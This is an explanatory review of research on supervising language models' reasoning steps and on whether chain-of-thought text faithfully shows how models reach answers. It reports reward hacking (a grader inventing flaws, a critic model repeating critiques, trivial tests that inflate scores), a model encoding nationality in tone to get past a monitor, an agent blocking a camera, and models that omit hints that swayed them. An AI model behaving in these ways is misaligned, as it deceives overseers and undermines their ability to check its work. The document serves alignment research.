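The proofs for the 123 libraries also depend on a world model, a mathematical description of a RISC-V processor and of how Linux treats a running program. They suggest that the approach is most likely to work in cases like this one, where people designed the processor and published its rules, and anyone can test the description against a real chip. Even so, the description leaves out hardware faults and programs that do several things at once.

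## Does supervising a model's reasoning steps make its answers more reliable?

A proof checker can reject a faulty step because formal logic has exact rules. Most of the reasoning people want from language models is in ordinary words and follows no such rules, so a person or another model has to judge the steps. *Process supervision* trains a model with feedback on each step of its reasoning, while *outcome supervision* gives feedback only on the final result.

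### The argument for supervising steps

Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun argued for process supervision in Ought's *The spectrum* (2022). Ought, a research organisation, was then working on AI for scientific literature reviews. They point out that people already trust many results because they understand how someone produced them. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and the plan for unfolding them well. Archaeologists date the first stone tools by reasoning about the sediment around them, with no record to check the date against.

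AI could be especially useful for long-range forecasting, policy and research, where results often arrive too late or cost too much for developers to train on them. The European trial of prostate screening took 23 years to produce its latest estimate, and a developer would need thousands of such results. Developers who train on results anyway must use something they can measure sooner, such as whether a plan looks successful to the person scoring it. A capable system may then score well more easily by corrupting the measurement than by doing the job. Stuhlmüller and Byun argue that if developers instead reward each reasoning step that people can see makes sense, the system has no measure of results to game.

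The argument also assumes that people can split a long task into short ones that make sense on their own, which Ought calls the fundamental problem. People must be able to tell good steps from bad ones, and good steps must add up to a good result. The score for steps must be harder to game than the score for results. The method must also work well enough for developers to choose it. Stuhlmüller and Byun concede that outcome training has usually prevailed. Early image-recognition and language-processing systems had a structure that people could follow, but systems trained end to end worked much better and replaced them.

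Researchers have tested these assumptions mostly in mathematics, where they can easily check which method gives more right answers. Mathematics is also where process supervision is least needed. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues expected the two kinds of feedback to agree more closely in mathematics than elsewhere, because wrong steps there usually lead to a wrong answer.

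### How a reward model scores a solution

People cannot score every step that a model writes in training, so developers train a second model, called a *reward model*, to predict the scores. An *outcome reward model* learns from solutions that a program has marked right or wrong by comparing the final answer with the known one. A *process reward model* learns from labels, usually provided by people, on the individual steps.

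Suppose a baker makes 6 trays of 8 rolls, sells 15 rolls and packs the rest in bags of 3. How many bags does the baker fill? A model might write any of these solutions:

| Solution | Steps | Outcome label | Process labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 × 8 = 48; 48 − 15 = 33; 33 ÷ 3 = 11 | Right | Right, right, right |
| B | 6 × 8 = 46; 46 − 15 = 33; 33 ÷ 3 = 11 | Right | Wrong at the first step |
| C | 6 × 8 = 48; 48 − 15 = 33; 33 ÷ 3 = 12 | Wrong | Right, right, wrong |

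Solution B's multiplication comes out two rolls short, and a mistake in its subtraction adds them back. The outcome label gives B the same credit as A and gives C none, although C contains only one mistake. Real models make mistakes like B's. One of Uesato and colleagues' models was asked how many face masks a man uses in two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. It wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" and still reached the right answer, 12.

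Developers can use a reward model to supply the reward in training, or to choose the best of many finished solutions. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, did the latter. Their process reward model estimated the probability that each step was correct, and they multiplied the estimates:

score = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

If the model gave A's steps probabilities of 0.98, 0.97 and 0.99, A would score their product, 0.94. B might score 0.10 × 0.20 × 0.95, or about 0.02, and C 0.98 × 0.97 × 0.05, or about 0.05. An outcome reward model that predicted its labels perfectly would score the three solutions 1, 1 and 0. Multiplying penalises length, as the all-or-nothing scoring of the sepsis bundle does. A correct solution with 20 steps, each rated 0.98, scores only 0.67.

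### School sums and competition problems

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind trained a language model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. In the most outcome-based version, the model learned from its own solutions that reached the right answer. In the process-based version, it learned to imitate solutions written by people, including the steps. Each system then wrote 96 solutions to each problem and chose one by a majority vote on the answer or by using a reward model.

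| What the model learned from | How it chose | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Worked solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Right answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Worked solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Worked solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

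Learning from worked solutions hardly changed the share of wrong answers but greatly reduced the share of right answers with faulty reasoning. With majority voting, about 61% of the outcome-trained system's solutions had both a correct answer and sound reasoning (0.765 × 0.802), compared with 69% for the system trained on worked solutions. This difference would matter more to a pupil learning from the explanation than to someone who needed only the answer. The outcome method also required much less labelling, since it needed only the answer to each problem and not a full worked solution.

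The figures for faulty reasoning are rough, because they rest on 200 solutions per system and the raters often disagreed. The 19.8% figure would be 7.9% if errors counted only when both raters found one, and 31.7% if one rater was enough. Such disagreement over school maths problems is a reason for caution about Stuhlmüller and Byun's argument, which depends on people being able to recognise a good step.

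Choosing answers with a process reward model was only slightly better than choosing them with an outcome reward model, probably because the outcome reward model had also learned to judge steps. Uesato and colleagues found that its predictions agreed with the labels for correct steps 85% of the time, but with the final-answer labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Recognising a bad step was probably easier for the model than working out the answer. A model trained on outcomes may not learn to penalise bad steps that improve the outcome. For example, clients may give higher ratings to an adviser who flatters them, and a reward model trained on those ratings would not learn to penalise flattery.

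Lightman and colleagues, at OpenAI, reached a more favourable result six months later with harder competition problems and a stronger model, GPT-4. People labelled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions. The process reward model picked a solution with the right answer for 78.2% of 500 test problems, well ahead of an outcome reward model and majority voting, and its lead grew when there were more solutions to choose from. On science and mathematics exams too new to be in GPT-4's training data, the process reward model scored 72.9%, the outcome reward model 63.8% and majority voting 61.3%. The outcome reward model did worse than majority voting on all three Advanced Placement exams, in calculus, chemistry and physics.

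The large comparison was not quite fair, because the two reward models were trained on different solutions. The process reward model was trained mostly on convincing solutions with wrong answers, while the outcome reward model was trained on ten times as many solutions, chosen at random. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment in which they trained several small reward models on identical solutions, using labels from the large process reward model instead of the labellers. The models trained on step labels did best at every amount of data. Those trained only on whether the large model had found any error in the solution came next, and those trained on final answers came last. The gap between the last two groups probably comes from solutions like B, which a final-answer check marks as right. The gap between the first two groups shows the value of knowing where the error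 is.

The two studies probably disagree mainly because they used different amounts of feedback. Uesato and colleagues trained their process reward model on 9,856 step labels, about an eightieth as many as Lightman and colleagues used. Lightman and colleagues found that a little process feedback worked about as well as a lot of outcome feedback, which matches the earlier study, and that process feedback did better as they added more of it. The difficulty of the problems may matter too. When most attempts at a hard problem contain an error, marking one more attempt wrong gives a reward model very little information.

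Both studies support the assumption that better steps lead to better answers, at least in mathematics, but Lightman and colleagues used their reward model only to choose among finished solutions. They deliberately did not use it to train the model that wrote the solutions, so the study could not show whether such training would teach that model to fool the reward model. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* cautions that nobody knew how far the result would extend beyond mathematics.

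### Can feedback on results do the same job?

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) proved in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that, under certain conditions, outcome supervision does not need far more data than supervising each step. Many researchers had expected that it would, because when a 20-step solution fails, the outcome label does not show which step was wrong.

Their method starts with a stored collection of attempts, each with only a total score, and finds the step scores whose sums best match those totals. A shopper could similarly work out the price of each item from enough receipts that show only what was bought and the total. The developer can then use the estimated step scores in any training method that requires them. With high probability, the error in predicting how well a new strategy will perform is at most a constant times

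H^(3/2) × √(C × log(|R|/δ) / n)

H is the number of steps, n is the number of stored attempts, |R| is the number of scoring functions considered, and δ is the chance that the bound fails. The most important term, C, is the largest factor by which the new strategy makes some move in some situation more often than the strategy that produced the data. If C is large, the data contain few examples of what the new strategy does.

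Earlier analyses compared how often the two strategies produce each complete sequence of moves. Suppose both strategies always face the same 20 situations, and in each one the new strategy always makes a move that the old one made half the time. The new strategy makes each of these moves twice as often, so C is 2. But it produces the complete sequence about a million times as often (2²⁰), so an analysis based on complete sequences would require an enormous amount of data.

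The theorem is less reassuring for language models than it first appears. A robot can reach the same position by many routes, so data from one route help it on another. For a language model that writes one word or fragment at a time, the situation is the entire text so far, so once two solutions diverge, they never reach the same situation again. Jia and colleagues acknowledge, when discussing a popular way of training on human preferences, that C becomes essentially the ratio for whole sequences. In the 20-step example, C would again be about a million.

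The theorem also assumes that the total score is the sum of the true step scores. Solution B breaks this assumption if a wrong step scores zero, because it has two wrong steps and a perfect outcome. If the total sometimes leaves out a step's score, no amount of outcome data will reveal that score. The theorem is therefore about how efficiently developers can learn from an accurate measure of results, so it doesn't address Stuhlmüller and Byun's worry about inaccurate ones.

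Many developers already produce step labels from results, because human labels are expensive. They have a model complete a partly finished solution many times and count how often it reaches the right answer. If a step raises the success rate from 30% to 60%, developers can reward the change, 0.3, or the new level, 0.6. Jia and colleagues proved that rewarding the change leads to the same best strategy as rewarding results directly. Rewarding the level can lead to a worse strategy, because a model may earn rewards for promising intermediate steps even when the result is poor. Either way, the labels inherit the faults of the outcome measure, so a mistake that happens to make the right answer more likely gets a good label.

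### Why DeepSeek dropped step rewards

The most prominent case for outcome supervision is *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero to reason without scoring the model's reasoning. A program checked the model's final answers to mathematics problems and ran tests on its code. The model also received a reward for marking where its reasoning began and ended. During training, its average score on AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

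DeepSeek's researchers avoided reward models for reasoning tasks, whether the models scored steps or results, because they had found that large-scale training leads to *reward hacking*, in which a model gets a high reward in a way its developers did not want. Retraining the reward model would also have taken a lot of computing power. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), DeepSeek had tried process reward models early in the project and given up on them. The researchers found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to judge whether an intermediate step was correct, and process supervision assumes that both can be done. This evidence is the judgment of experienced engineers rather than a controlled comparison, but it covers training on a scale that the two earlier studies did not attempt.

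Even a good grader can fail in such training. Suppose it accepts every correct solution and only 1% of wrong ones. If 500 of 1,000 attempts at an easy problem are correct, it accepts 500 correct solutions and 5 wrong ones. If only 5 of 1,000 attempts at a hard problem are correct, it accepts those 5 along with about 10 wrong ones. Training then makes whatever the grader accepted more common, including the tricks that got wrong solutions accepted, so the grader starts to accept more than 1% of wrong solutions.

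Without a reward for readable reasoning, R1-Zero sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one chain of thought, which made it hard to follow. For the later model, R1, DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language. This slightly reduced performance, but the researchers kept it because people preferred the result. They had also suspected that making a model reason as people do would stop it from finding better methods. If so, Stuhlmüller and Byun's approach would limit a model even when people judge every step correctly.

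### Grading whole proofs

Checking the final answer is useless when the task is to prove a theorem. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo et al., 2025) reports that models rewarded for final answers still often wrote invalid proofs and often accepted invalid proofs as correct. So DeepSeek returned to judging reasoning, but graded each proof as a whole instead of labelling every step. A complete and rigorous proof scored 1, a generally sound proof with minor errors or gaps scored 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed proof scored 0.

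Researchers trained a model to grade proofs by rewarding it for matching mathematicians' scores on an initial set. The reward was 1 minus the difference between the model's score and the mathematicians' score. But the grader could earn the full reward by giving a bad proof the right score while describing flaws that did not exist. It had the same problem as solution B because the reward depended only on its final answer. The researchers then trained a second grader to check whether the flaws were real and justified the score. With this extra feedback, the average quality of the first grader's analyses, as judged by the second grader, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the first grader's scores remained as accurate as before.

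The model that writes the proofs also had to grade its own work. If it used the required format, its reward was

0.76 × grade of the proof + 0.24 × quality of the self-assessment

The second term depends on whether the model scored its own proof correctly and described its flaws accurately. A worthless proof receives a reward of 0 if the model rates it perfect, and 0.24 if the model rates it worthless and correctly explains why. Before this training, the model tended to rate its proofs as correct even when the grader could easily find mistakes.

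Human experts marked the final results. The system fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. For the hardest problems, it wrote dozens of proofs, checked each one 64 times and revised the best. The solved problems all had proofs that passed all 64 checks. The same model made every check, so it could have missed the same error each time, but the experts' marks suggest that this was rare.

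The Putnam score is good evidence that developers can train a model against a learned grader of reasoning without ruining the model. It does not show that good steps are a sign of a good answer, because a proof has no answer separate from its steps.

### Graders that miss errors or reward the wrong thing

Models without such training are not very good at finding faulty steps. In *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked four small models, including GPT-5.4-nano and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, to find the errors in solutions. The models identified the first error between 58% and 66% of the time. Larger models would probably do better.

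Ling and colleagues then told the models the correct final answer. This made no significant difference in 11 of 12 comparisons, covering four models and three kinds of error. A grader that knows the right answer can tell that solution C has gone wrong somewhere, but this doesn't help with solution B. Ling and colleagues therefore propose generating several solutions instead and keeping the steps that tend to recur. This should remove careless slips, but a misconception that appears in most of the solutions would remain.

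A model can also learn to raise its process reward without reasoning better. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), researchers trained a model to judge answers and write critiques of them, and gave it a process reward when its critiques resembled those written by people. At first they measured how many of the human critic's points the model included, and it learned to write far too many critiques. They then switched to a measure that also penalized irrelevant points. Late in training, the model learned to repeat the same critique over and over, which made its responses very long and raised its process reward while its outcome reward fell. The researchers dealt with this by having the grader check for repetition first.

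This is Goodhart's law applied to reasoning steps, and it contradicts the idea that models can't game process supervision. The researchers noticed the problem partly because they also measured outcomes. In the tasks that Stuhlmüller and Byun most wanted to help with, nobody would have an outcome score for comparison.

A program would be harder to fool than a learned grader. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that a process reward model is as open to gaming as any other learned grader, and proposes checks based on the kind of input and output each operation should have. A program can apply these checks exactly, without human labels, but they would catch only some errors. A rule that the product of two whole numbers must be a whole number would accept 46 rolls when the correct answer is 48.

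### Rewarding foresight instead of results

Even grading each step perfectly might not stop a model from gaming the final result. In ordinary reward training, a model learns to choose early steps that lead to high rewards later. If a developer rewards both the steps and the result, the model learns to take steps that look good and also raise the final score, whether legitimately or by cheating.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose removing that connection. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Each action earns an immediate reward plus an overseer's estimate of how useful it will be later, and nothing that happens afterwards changes the reward for that action:

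Ordinary training: reward now + all later rewards

MONA: reward now + overseer's approval now

The model can still carry out long plans, but only if the overseer can see in advance that each step will help. *Thoughts on Process-Based Supervision* treats MONA as a newer name for the idea that Stuhlmüller and Byun defended, which goes back mainly to the AI researcher Paul Christiano.

In the first of three experiments at Google DeepMind, a model wrote ten tests for a programming task and then wrote a program to pass them. A grader checked that the tests were correct, but not that they covered enough cases. If the task were to decide whether a triangle has two equal sides, a model could write ten correct tests whose answers are all "yes", and then a program that always answers "yes".

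The tests counted for a tenth as much as the program. Suppose that thorough and trivial tests both earn the full 0.1 for correctness, and that the program passes 60% of the thorough tests but all of the trivial ones. The totals are then 0.7 and 1.1, so ordinary training favours trivial tests. MONA compares only the rewards for writing the tests, which are 0.1 in both cases, so it favours neither. Consistent with this, the model with ordinary training earned a higher measured reward, but the model trained with MONA did better on a separate set of high-quality tests.

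In the second experiment, a model rewrote loan applications without the applicant's nationality, then decided each one from the rewritten text alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the right decision perfectly, while the applicant's cash flow matched the right decision only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through tone. It described a Welsh teacher's finances in neutral terms, but raised doubts about the same finances when the applicant was English. Its steps passed the monitor, although they concealed the basis for the decision. When the researchers swapped the nationalities, its performance fell sharply. The model trained with MONA was unaffected, and made about as many right decisions as anyone could without knowing nationality.

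In the third experiment, a simulated agent on a grid was supposed to push one box into a hole in view of a camera. An agent that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera with one box so that it could score with both, but an agent trained with MONA did not. When the researchers made the overseer's foresight less accurate, the MONA agent had to plan further ahead to do the task, but it still succeeded without cheating over a range of planning lengths.

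The researchers designed these tasks to make cheating attractive, and the two with language models had only two steps, so the results show that the method can work but not how well it would work in practice. They also show how easily a developer could undo it. In the loan task, the researchers tried replacing the overseer's judgement with a reward for rewritten applications that led a fixed copy of the model to the right decision, and the hidden signals came back. Step labels that developers produce by completing a solution many times have the same weakness, because they also depend on results.

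MONA also cannot prevent cheating within a single step. In the programming task, a model could write code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. Developers therefore have to choose steps small enough for an overseer to judge, so they again face the problem of dividing up the task.

MONA's main drawback is that a model trained with it will almost always earn less measured reward than one trained in the ordinary way, because it learns only strategies whose value the overseer can see in advance. If the overseer's foresight is perfect, MONA can still find the best strategy, and if the overseer can predict how well an expert would do from each position, the model will do at least as well as that expert. In 2025 Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of the time, for which they thought monitoring and correction would be enough.

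Their example of what MONA could lose is a move by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, in its 2016 match against Lee Sedol. Top players thought move 37 of the second game was a blunder, but it turned out to be brilliant. AlphaGo could learn such moves safely because the rules of Go define exactly who has won. When an AI system makes a similarly baffling choice about a company's finances or a country's vaccine policy, the people overseeing it may not be able to tell whether it has found a better option or a flaw in how they score it.

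## Does a model's written reasoning show how it reached its answer?

Process supervision does not show that the steps a model writes down produced its answer, though researchers often assume they did. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chain of thought treat it as a way to interpret the model, including 16 of 42 papers on medical AI.

A chain of thought is *valid* if its steps support the answer, *faithful* if those steps produced the answer, and *complete* if it leaves out nothing decisive. *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a model whose reasoning can be valid without being faithful or complete. One task was to find the fewest swaps that would make the digits 10001111001110 alternate, or to answer −1 if this is impossible. The researchers included the answer in the question and asked for "plausible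 reasoning" to go with it. A model could reason that the string has eight 1s and six 0s, that an alternating string of 14 digits needs seven of each, and that swapping digits never changes the totals, so the answer is −1. This reasoning would be valid but not faithful, because the model was given the answer, and it would also be incomplete if it left that out.

The researchers trained this model on the same chains of thought as a comparison model that was not given the answers. The same chain of thought can therefore be faithful from one model and unfaithful from another, so reading it is not enough to judge whether it is faithful. Reasoning can also be faithful but invalid. If a model actually calculated that 6 trays of 8 rolls make 46 rolls, a chain of thought containing that mistake accurately reports the calculation.

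### Planting a hint

The most common test is to ask a model a question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably caused the switch, so a complete chain of thought should mention it.

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 worked examples in which the right answer was always option A, or told the models which answer a user favoured. Accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points across 13 reasoning tasks. The researchers read 426 explanations of the biased answers, and only one mentioned the bias.

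In 2025 Anthropic ran a similar test on newer models trained to reason at length. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), when a hint had changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. The chains of thought that left out the hint were longer than those that mentioned it, so length is not evidence that an explanation is complete.

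Young extended the test to 12 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, using 498 multiple-choice questions. The models acknowledged the hints at an average rate of 69.7%, ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models did not consistently acknowledge hints more often. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8%, nearly double its rate in Anthropic's study, probably in part because Young's hints were more explicit and the standard for what counted as acknowledgement was looser.

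The rates also depend heavily on who or what reads the reasoning:

| What the hint told the model | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to phrase matching and a panel of models |
|---|---|---|
| It had given this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor favoured this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata listed this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
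| The automatic grader expected this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone had obtained this answer without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

One method used Claude Sonnet 4 to judge whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The other accepted any reasoning that contained a phrase such as "the professor said", and sent only the remaining cases to three models for a vote. Reasoning that mentions the professor but describes reaching the same answer independently would pass the second test but could fail the first.

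People who see only the final answer learn much less than those who also see the reasoning. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint had changed the answer. The model mentioned the hint only in its reasoning in 55.4% of them, and only in its answer in 0.5%. The paper counted mentions by matching keywords, so a mention may not be an admission that the hint mattered.

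Real influences are usually subtler than a leaked answer. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 open-weight models clues about what a user would like to hear, then checked whether their reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer. In one scenario, a county board was voting on whether to resettle Afghan refugees, and the clues revealed the user's politics. The clues appeared either in the user's message or in material fetched by a software tool, such as emails. Some clues stated the preference outright, and others implied it.

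All 15 models recorded this decision less often when the clue came from a tool, and less often when they had to infer the preference. The share of answers that follow a preference silently is

share that follow the preference × (1 − share of those that record the decision)

If half the answers follow the preference and the model records its decision in 60% of those, it silently follows the preference in 20% of all cases (0.5 × 0.4). In the experiment, this share was between 3 and 21 percentage points higher for clues from tools than for clues in the user's message. Instructing the models to state the source of each piece of information narrowed the gap in seven models and widened it in four. In four of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because the models became less open about clues in the user's message.

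Another model, GPT-5.6-Luna, tried to detect tailored answers. It ranked a tailored answer above an untailored one 71% to 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Seeing the chain of thought as well as the answer improved this by at most two percentage points, and did not detectably improve it when the clue came from a tool. In Holmstrom's terms, the chain of thought added little information to the answer. A weaker detector, GPT-4o-mini, improved by two to three percentage points in every condition when it also saw the chain of thought.

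A hint test can show that a model's written reasoning leaves out something that changed its answer. But researchers can check only for the influences they know about, so they cannot conclude that a model which acknowledges planted hints would also acknowledge other influences.

### What an omission means

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that hint tests wrongly count incomplete reasoning as unfaithful. Suppose a professor's suggestion leads a model to look harder for evidence for option C, and the model chooses C because of the evidence it finds. If its written reasoning gives that evidence but omits the suggestion, the reasoning is faithful but incomplete.

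They tested three small models and found that at least 80% of chains of thought failed the hint test. To find out whether the text still influenced the answer, they swapped reasoning between versions of each question with and without the hint. The hint can raise the probability of its answer, C, in two ways:

directly: P(C | hint, old reasoning) − P(C | no hint, old reasoning)

through the text: P(C | no hint, new reasoning) − P(C | no hint, old reasoning)

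The old reasoning is what the model wrote without the hint, and the new reasoning is what it wrote when given the hint but without mentioning it. When the hint was a professor's suggestion, its effect through the written reasoning was above zero for every small model and task, and sometimes larger than its direct effect. Some of that effect may be trivial, because a chain of thought usually ends by stating an answer, which the model can copy. When the hint was metadata listing the answer, the direct effect was generally larger, which suggests that the model often used the reasoning to justify an answer it already had.

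Zaman and Srivastava also gave the models more attempts. Within 16 attempts, a small Gemma model had about a 90% chance of mentioning the professor at least once, while the other two small models stayed below 50%. If the attempts are independent, a 13% chance of a mention on each is enough to reach about 90% over 16 (1 − 0.87¹⁶), and someone checking a model's work normally reads only one chain of thought.

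Their distinction matters for understanding how models work, but it is less comforting to a user who wants to know whether the professor swayed the answer. The user can't find that out from reasoning that omits the professor, even if every step in it was genuine.

### Altering the reasoning

A second kind of test changes the reasoning itself. If a model gives the same answer after someone removes or corrupts its reasoning, the original reasoning may not have affected the answer. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, cut chains of thought short, or inserted a mistake and let the model continue from there.

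The experiments tested a model with 175 billion parameters on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time on algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of science questions. Without reasoning, the model got 96% of the easiest science questions right but only 28% of the algebra problems, so it needed reasoning much more for algebra.

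Lanham and colleagues also tested two ways a chain of thought might help even if its stated content did not matter. Replacing the reasoning with dots did not raise accuracy, so extra computing time alone did not explain the benefit. Rewording the reasoning hardly lowered accuracy, so the model was probably not relying on a code hidden in the phrasing. On seven of the eight sets, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer after reasoning more often than one with 175 billion. On the same task, better models may therefore rely less on what they write.

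Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, ran a larger test on Gemma-2-9B. They took questions the model had answered correctly in at least three steps, corrupted one step, deleted everything after it, and had the model continue. The corrupted step led to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases for grade-school mathematics, 22.3% for general knowledge and 40.9% for harder reasoning problems. Because the kinds of mistake differed between these sets, they also made the same kind of numerical change to harder arithmetic problems, and the rate rose to 64.5%. A second model, Llama-3.1-8B, showed the same increase with difficulty.

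If corrupting a step in the written reasoning changes the answer, the model is using the text, but the text may not describe the model's reasons. In the MONA experiment, for example, the rewritten loan applications determined the decisions but hid what those decisions were based on.

An unchanged answer is also ambiguous, because the model may have ignored the mistake or may have noticed and corrected it. Jia and Mu used another model to sort such cases, and the share it attributed to ignoring the mistake ranged from 4% to 89% depending on its instructions. Two people who checked 500 cases agreed every time on whether the mistake had led to a wrong answer, which makes that part of the result much more reliable.

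Developers can make a model's answer depend more on its written reasoning by having the model break the question into subquestions. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) found that corrupting the reasoning changed the answer much more often when the model had done this.

### Looking inside the model

A third approach compares the written reasoning with the model's internal computation. As a model processes text, it calculates long lists of numbers called *activations*. Researchers can fit a simple formula, called a *probe*, that uses these numbers to predict what the model will do.

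*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) reports that probes of a model's activations could predict its final answer before it had written any reasoning. The researchers then shifted the activations in the direction the probe associated with another answer, and the model changed its answer. When they pushed it towards a wrong answer, it sometimes made up facts to support that answer. At other times it stated true facts that did not support the answer, or got both the facts and the logic wrong.

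This is stronger evidence of reasoning after the fact than a failure to mention a hint, because the researchers changed the answer before the model wrote its reasons. But predicting an answer before the model writes its reasoning doesn't prove that the reasoning is useless. A chess player may favour a move at first sight and still reject it after working through the consequences. If a model sometimes does the same, a probe could predict most of its answers and the reasoning would still affect the rest.

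Researchers can also trace which internal calculations lead to a particular answer. Jia and Mu note that this can distinguish real calculation from rationalisation, but it takes a lot of work and so far covers only individual examples.

Tools that translate activations into words are easier to use on many cases, but they did not help in a test by Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*. Their system looks for odd behaviour in a model, edits the prompt and measures whether the behaviour changes. In one case, Gemma-3-27B had to explain the function

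randomNum(max, min) = floor(random × max) + min

where "random" is a number from 0 up to but not including 1, and "floor" rounds down. For randomNum(10, 2), the results run from 2 to 11, but Gemma misstated the range in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed "max" and "min" as "a" and "b", it did so only once in 30. The names had misled it.

Karvonen and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict which edits would change a model's behaviour. Its predictions were no better when it had any of three tools for reading activations than when it read the conversation alone. The tools often detected both the cause and the behaviour, but one of them explicitly connected the two for only 0.6% of the edits that changed behaviour. The main tests used models that did not write out their reasoning first, but a further test on a reasoning model gave the same result.

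### When the model has to write things down

The hints in most of these studies are easy to use. A model that reads "the answer is C" can answer C without any working. But a hard enough task may require a model to write down most of the steps, as a person does when multiplying two long numbers on paper. On this view, written reasoning is most informative when the model cannot do the task without it.

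METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested this in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). It gave Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen 3 235B mathematics problems they could not solve, along with clues to the answers. Some clues took several steps to work out, such as one that gave the answer as the number of characters in a line of Latin plus 4,002. The models could not use some of the clues without written reasoning. In 21,272 runs with those clues, METR found three in which a model plausibly neither showed its working nor mentioned the clue.

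This standard is looser than the one in ordinary hint tests. A model would pass if it worked through the clue correctly, even if it claimed to have seen the numbers in a dream. Models often failed the stricter standard, which required them to acknowledge the clue, even when the clue was complicated. The near-perfect result therefore shows that the models' working was visible, but not that they were honest about the source of that working.

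METR also built a detector that read the problem, the reasoning and the answer, but not the clue. It caught 99.3% of the runs in which a model had used a clue, and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the others. This gives a likelihood ratio of about 26, far higher than the 1.8 for a complete file in the grants agency. But if models used such clues in only 1% of runs, about four in five of the flagged runs would be false alarms.

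The detector's task was also easier than it would be in normal use. Without help, the model could not solve the problems that came with clues, but it had solved each of the others at least once in ten attempts. A long failure followed by a sudden correct answer would therefore be a strong sign of a clue, but there is no such sign when a model adjusts a political opinion to please a user.

In *LLM CoTs remain monitorable*, Dhoot (2026) repeated a related experiment on 11 models, using 60 questions for each. Every model followed simple hints without saying so more often than it chose the same wrong answers without a hint. The increase ranged from 3 percentage points to 38, with GPT-5.5 the highest. When the models had to calculate what the hint meant, the largest increase was 5 points. One such hint gave the answer as (X + D) mod 4, where X is 23, D is 3, and A counts as 0, B as 1 and so on.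 Dividing the sum, 26, by 4 leaves 2, so the hint points to C. Models that followed these hints usually showed the calculation, but most didn't follow them, so the experiment shows little about what a model would write if it were strongly inclined to use one.

It is also hard to tell which tasks require written reasoning. Some of Dhoot's hints asked for the remainder after dividing a product such as 381 × 350 by 4. Most of the models needed written reasoning for this, but Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not. Only the last two digits of each number affect the answer, so a model may be able to avoid the full multiplication. Even when models could use a hint without writing anything, they mentioned it more than 70% of the time. They did not need to mention it to use it, so further training could change this behavior.

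*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) argues that monitoring a model's written reasoning can fail even when the model needs that reasoning to complete the task. Models are also likely to need written reasoning for fewer tasks as they improve. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays press reports that OpenAI's Astra model would use "recurrent depth", a technique that lets a model do some of its reasoning outside the usual written sequence.

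### Reasons that people give

People also give reasons that did not produce their decisions. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, reviewed evidence that people may have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements. In one study, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it had affected their choice when asked. Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people explain their choices much as an outside observer would, by considering what could plausibly have caused them.

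False explanations of a choice can be hard to tell from genuine ones. In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (2006), Johansson, Hall and colleagues asked people to pick the more attractive of two faces and then explain their choice, but sometimes secretly swapped the photographs before asking for reasons. Many people did not notice and explained a choice they had not made. Their explanations differed very little from those of people who had received the face they chose.

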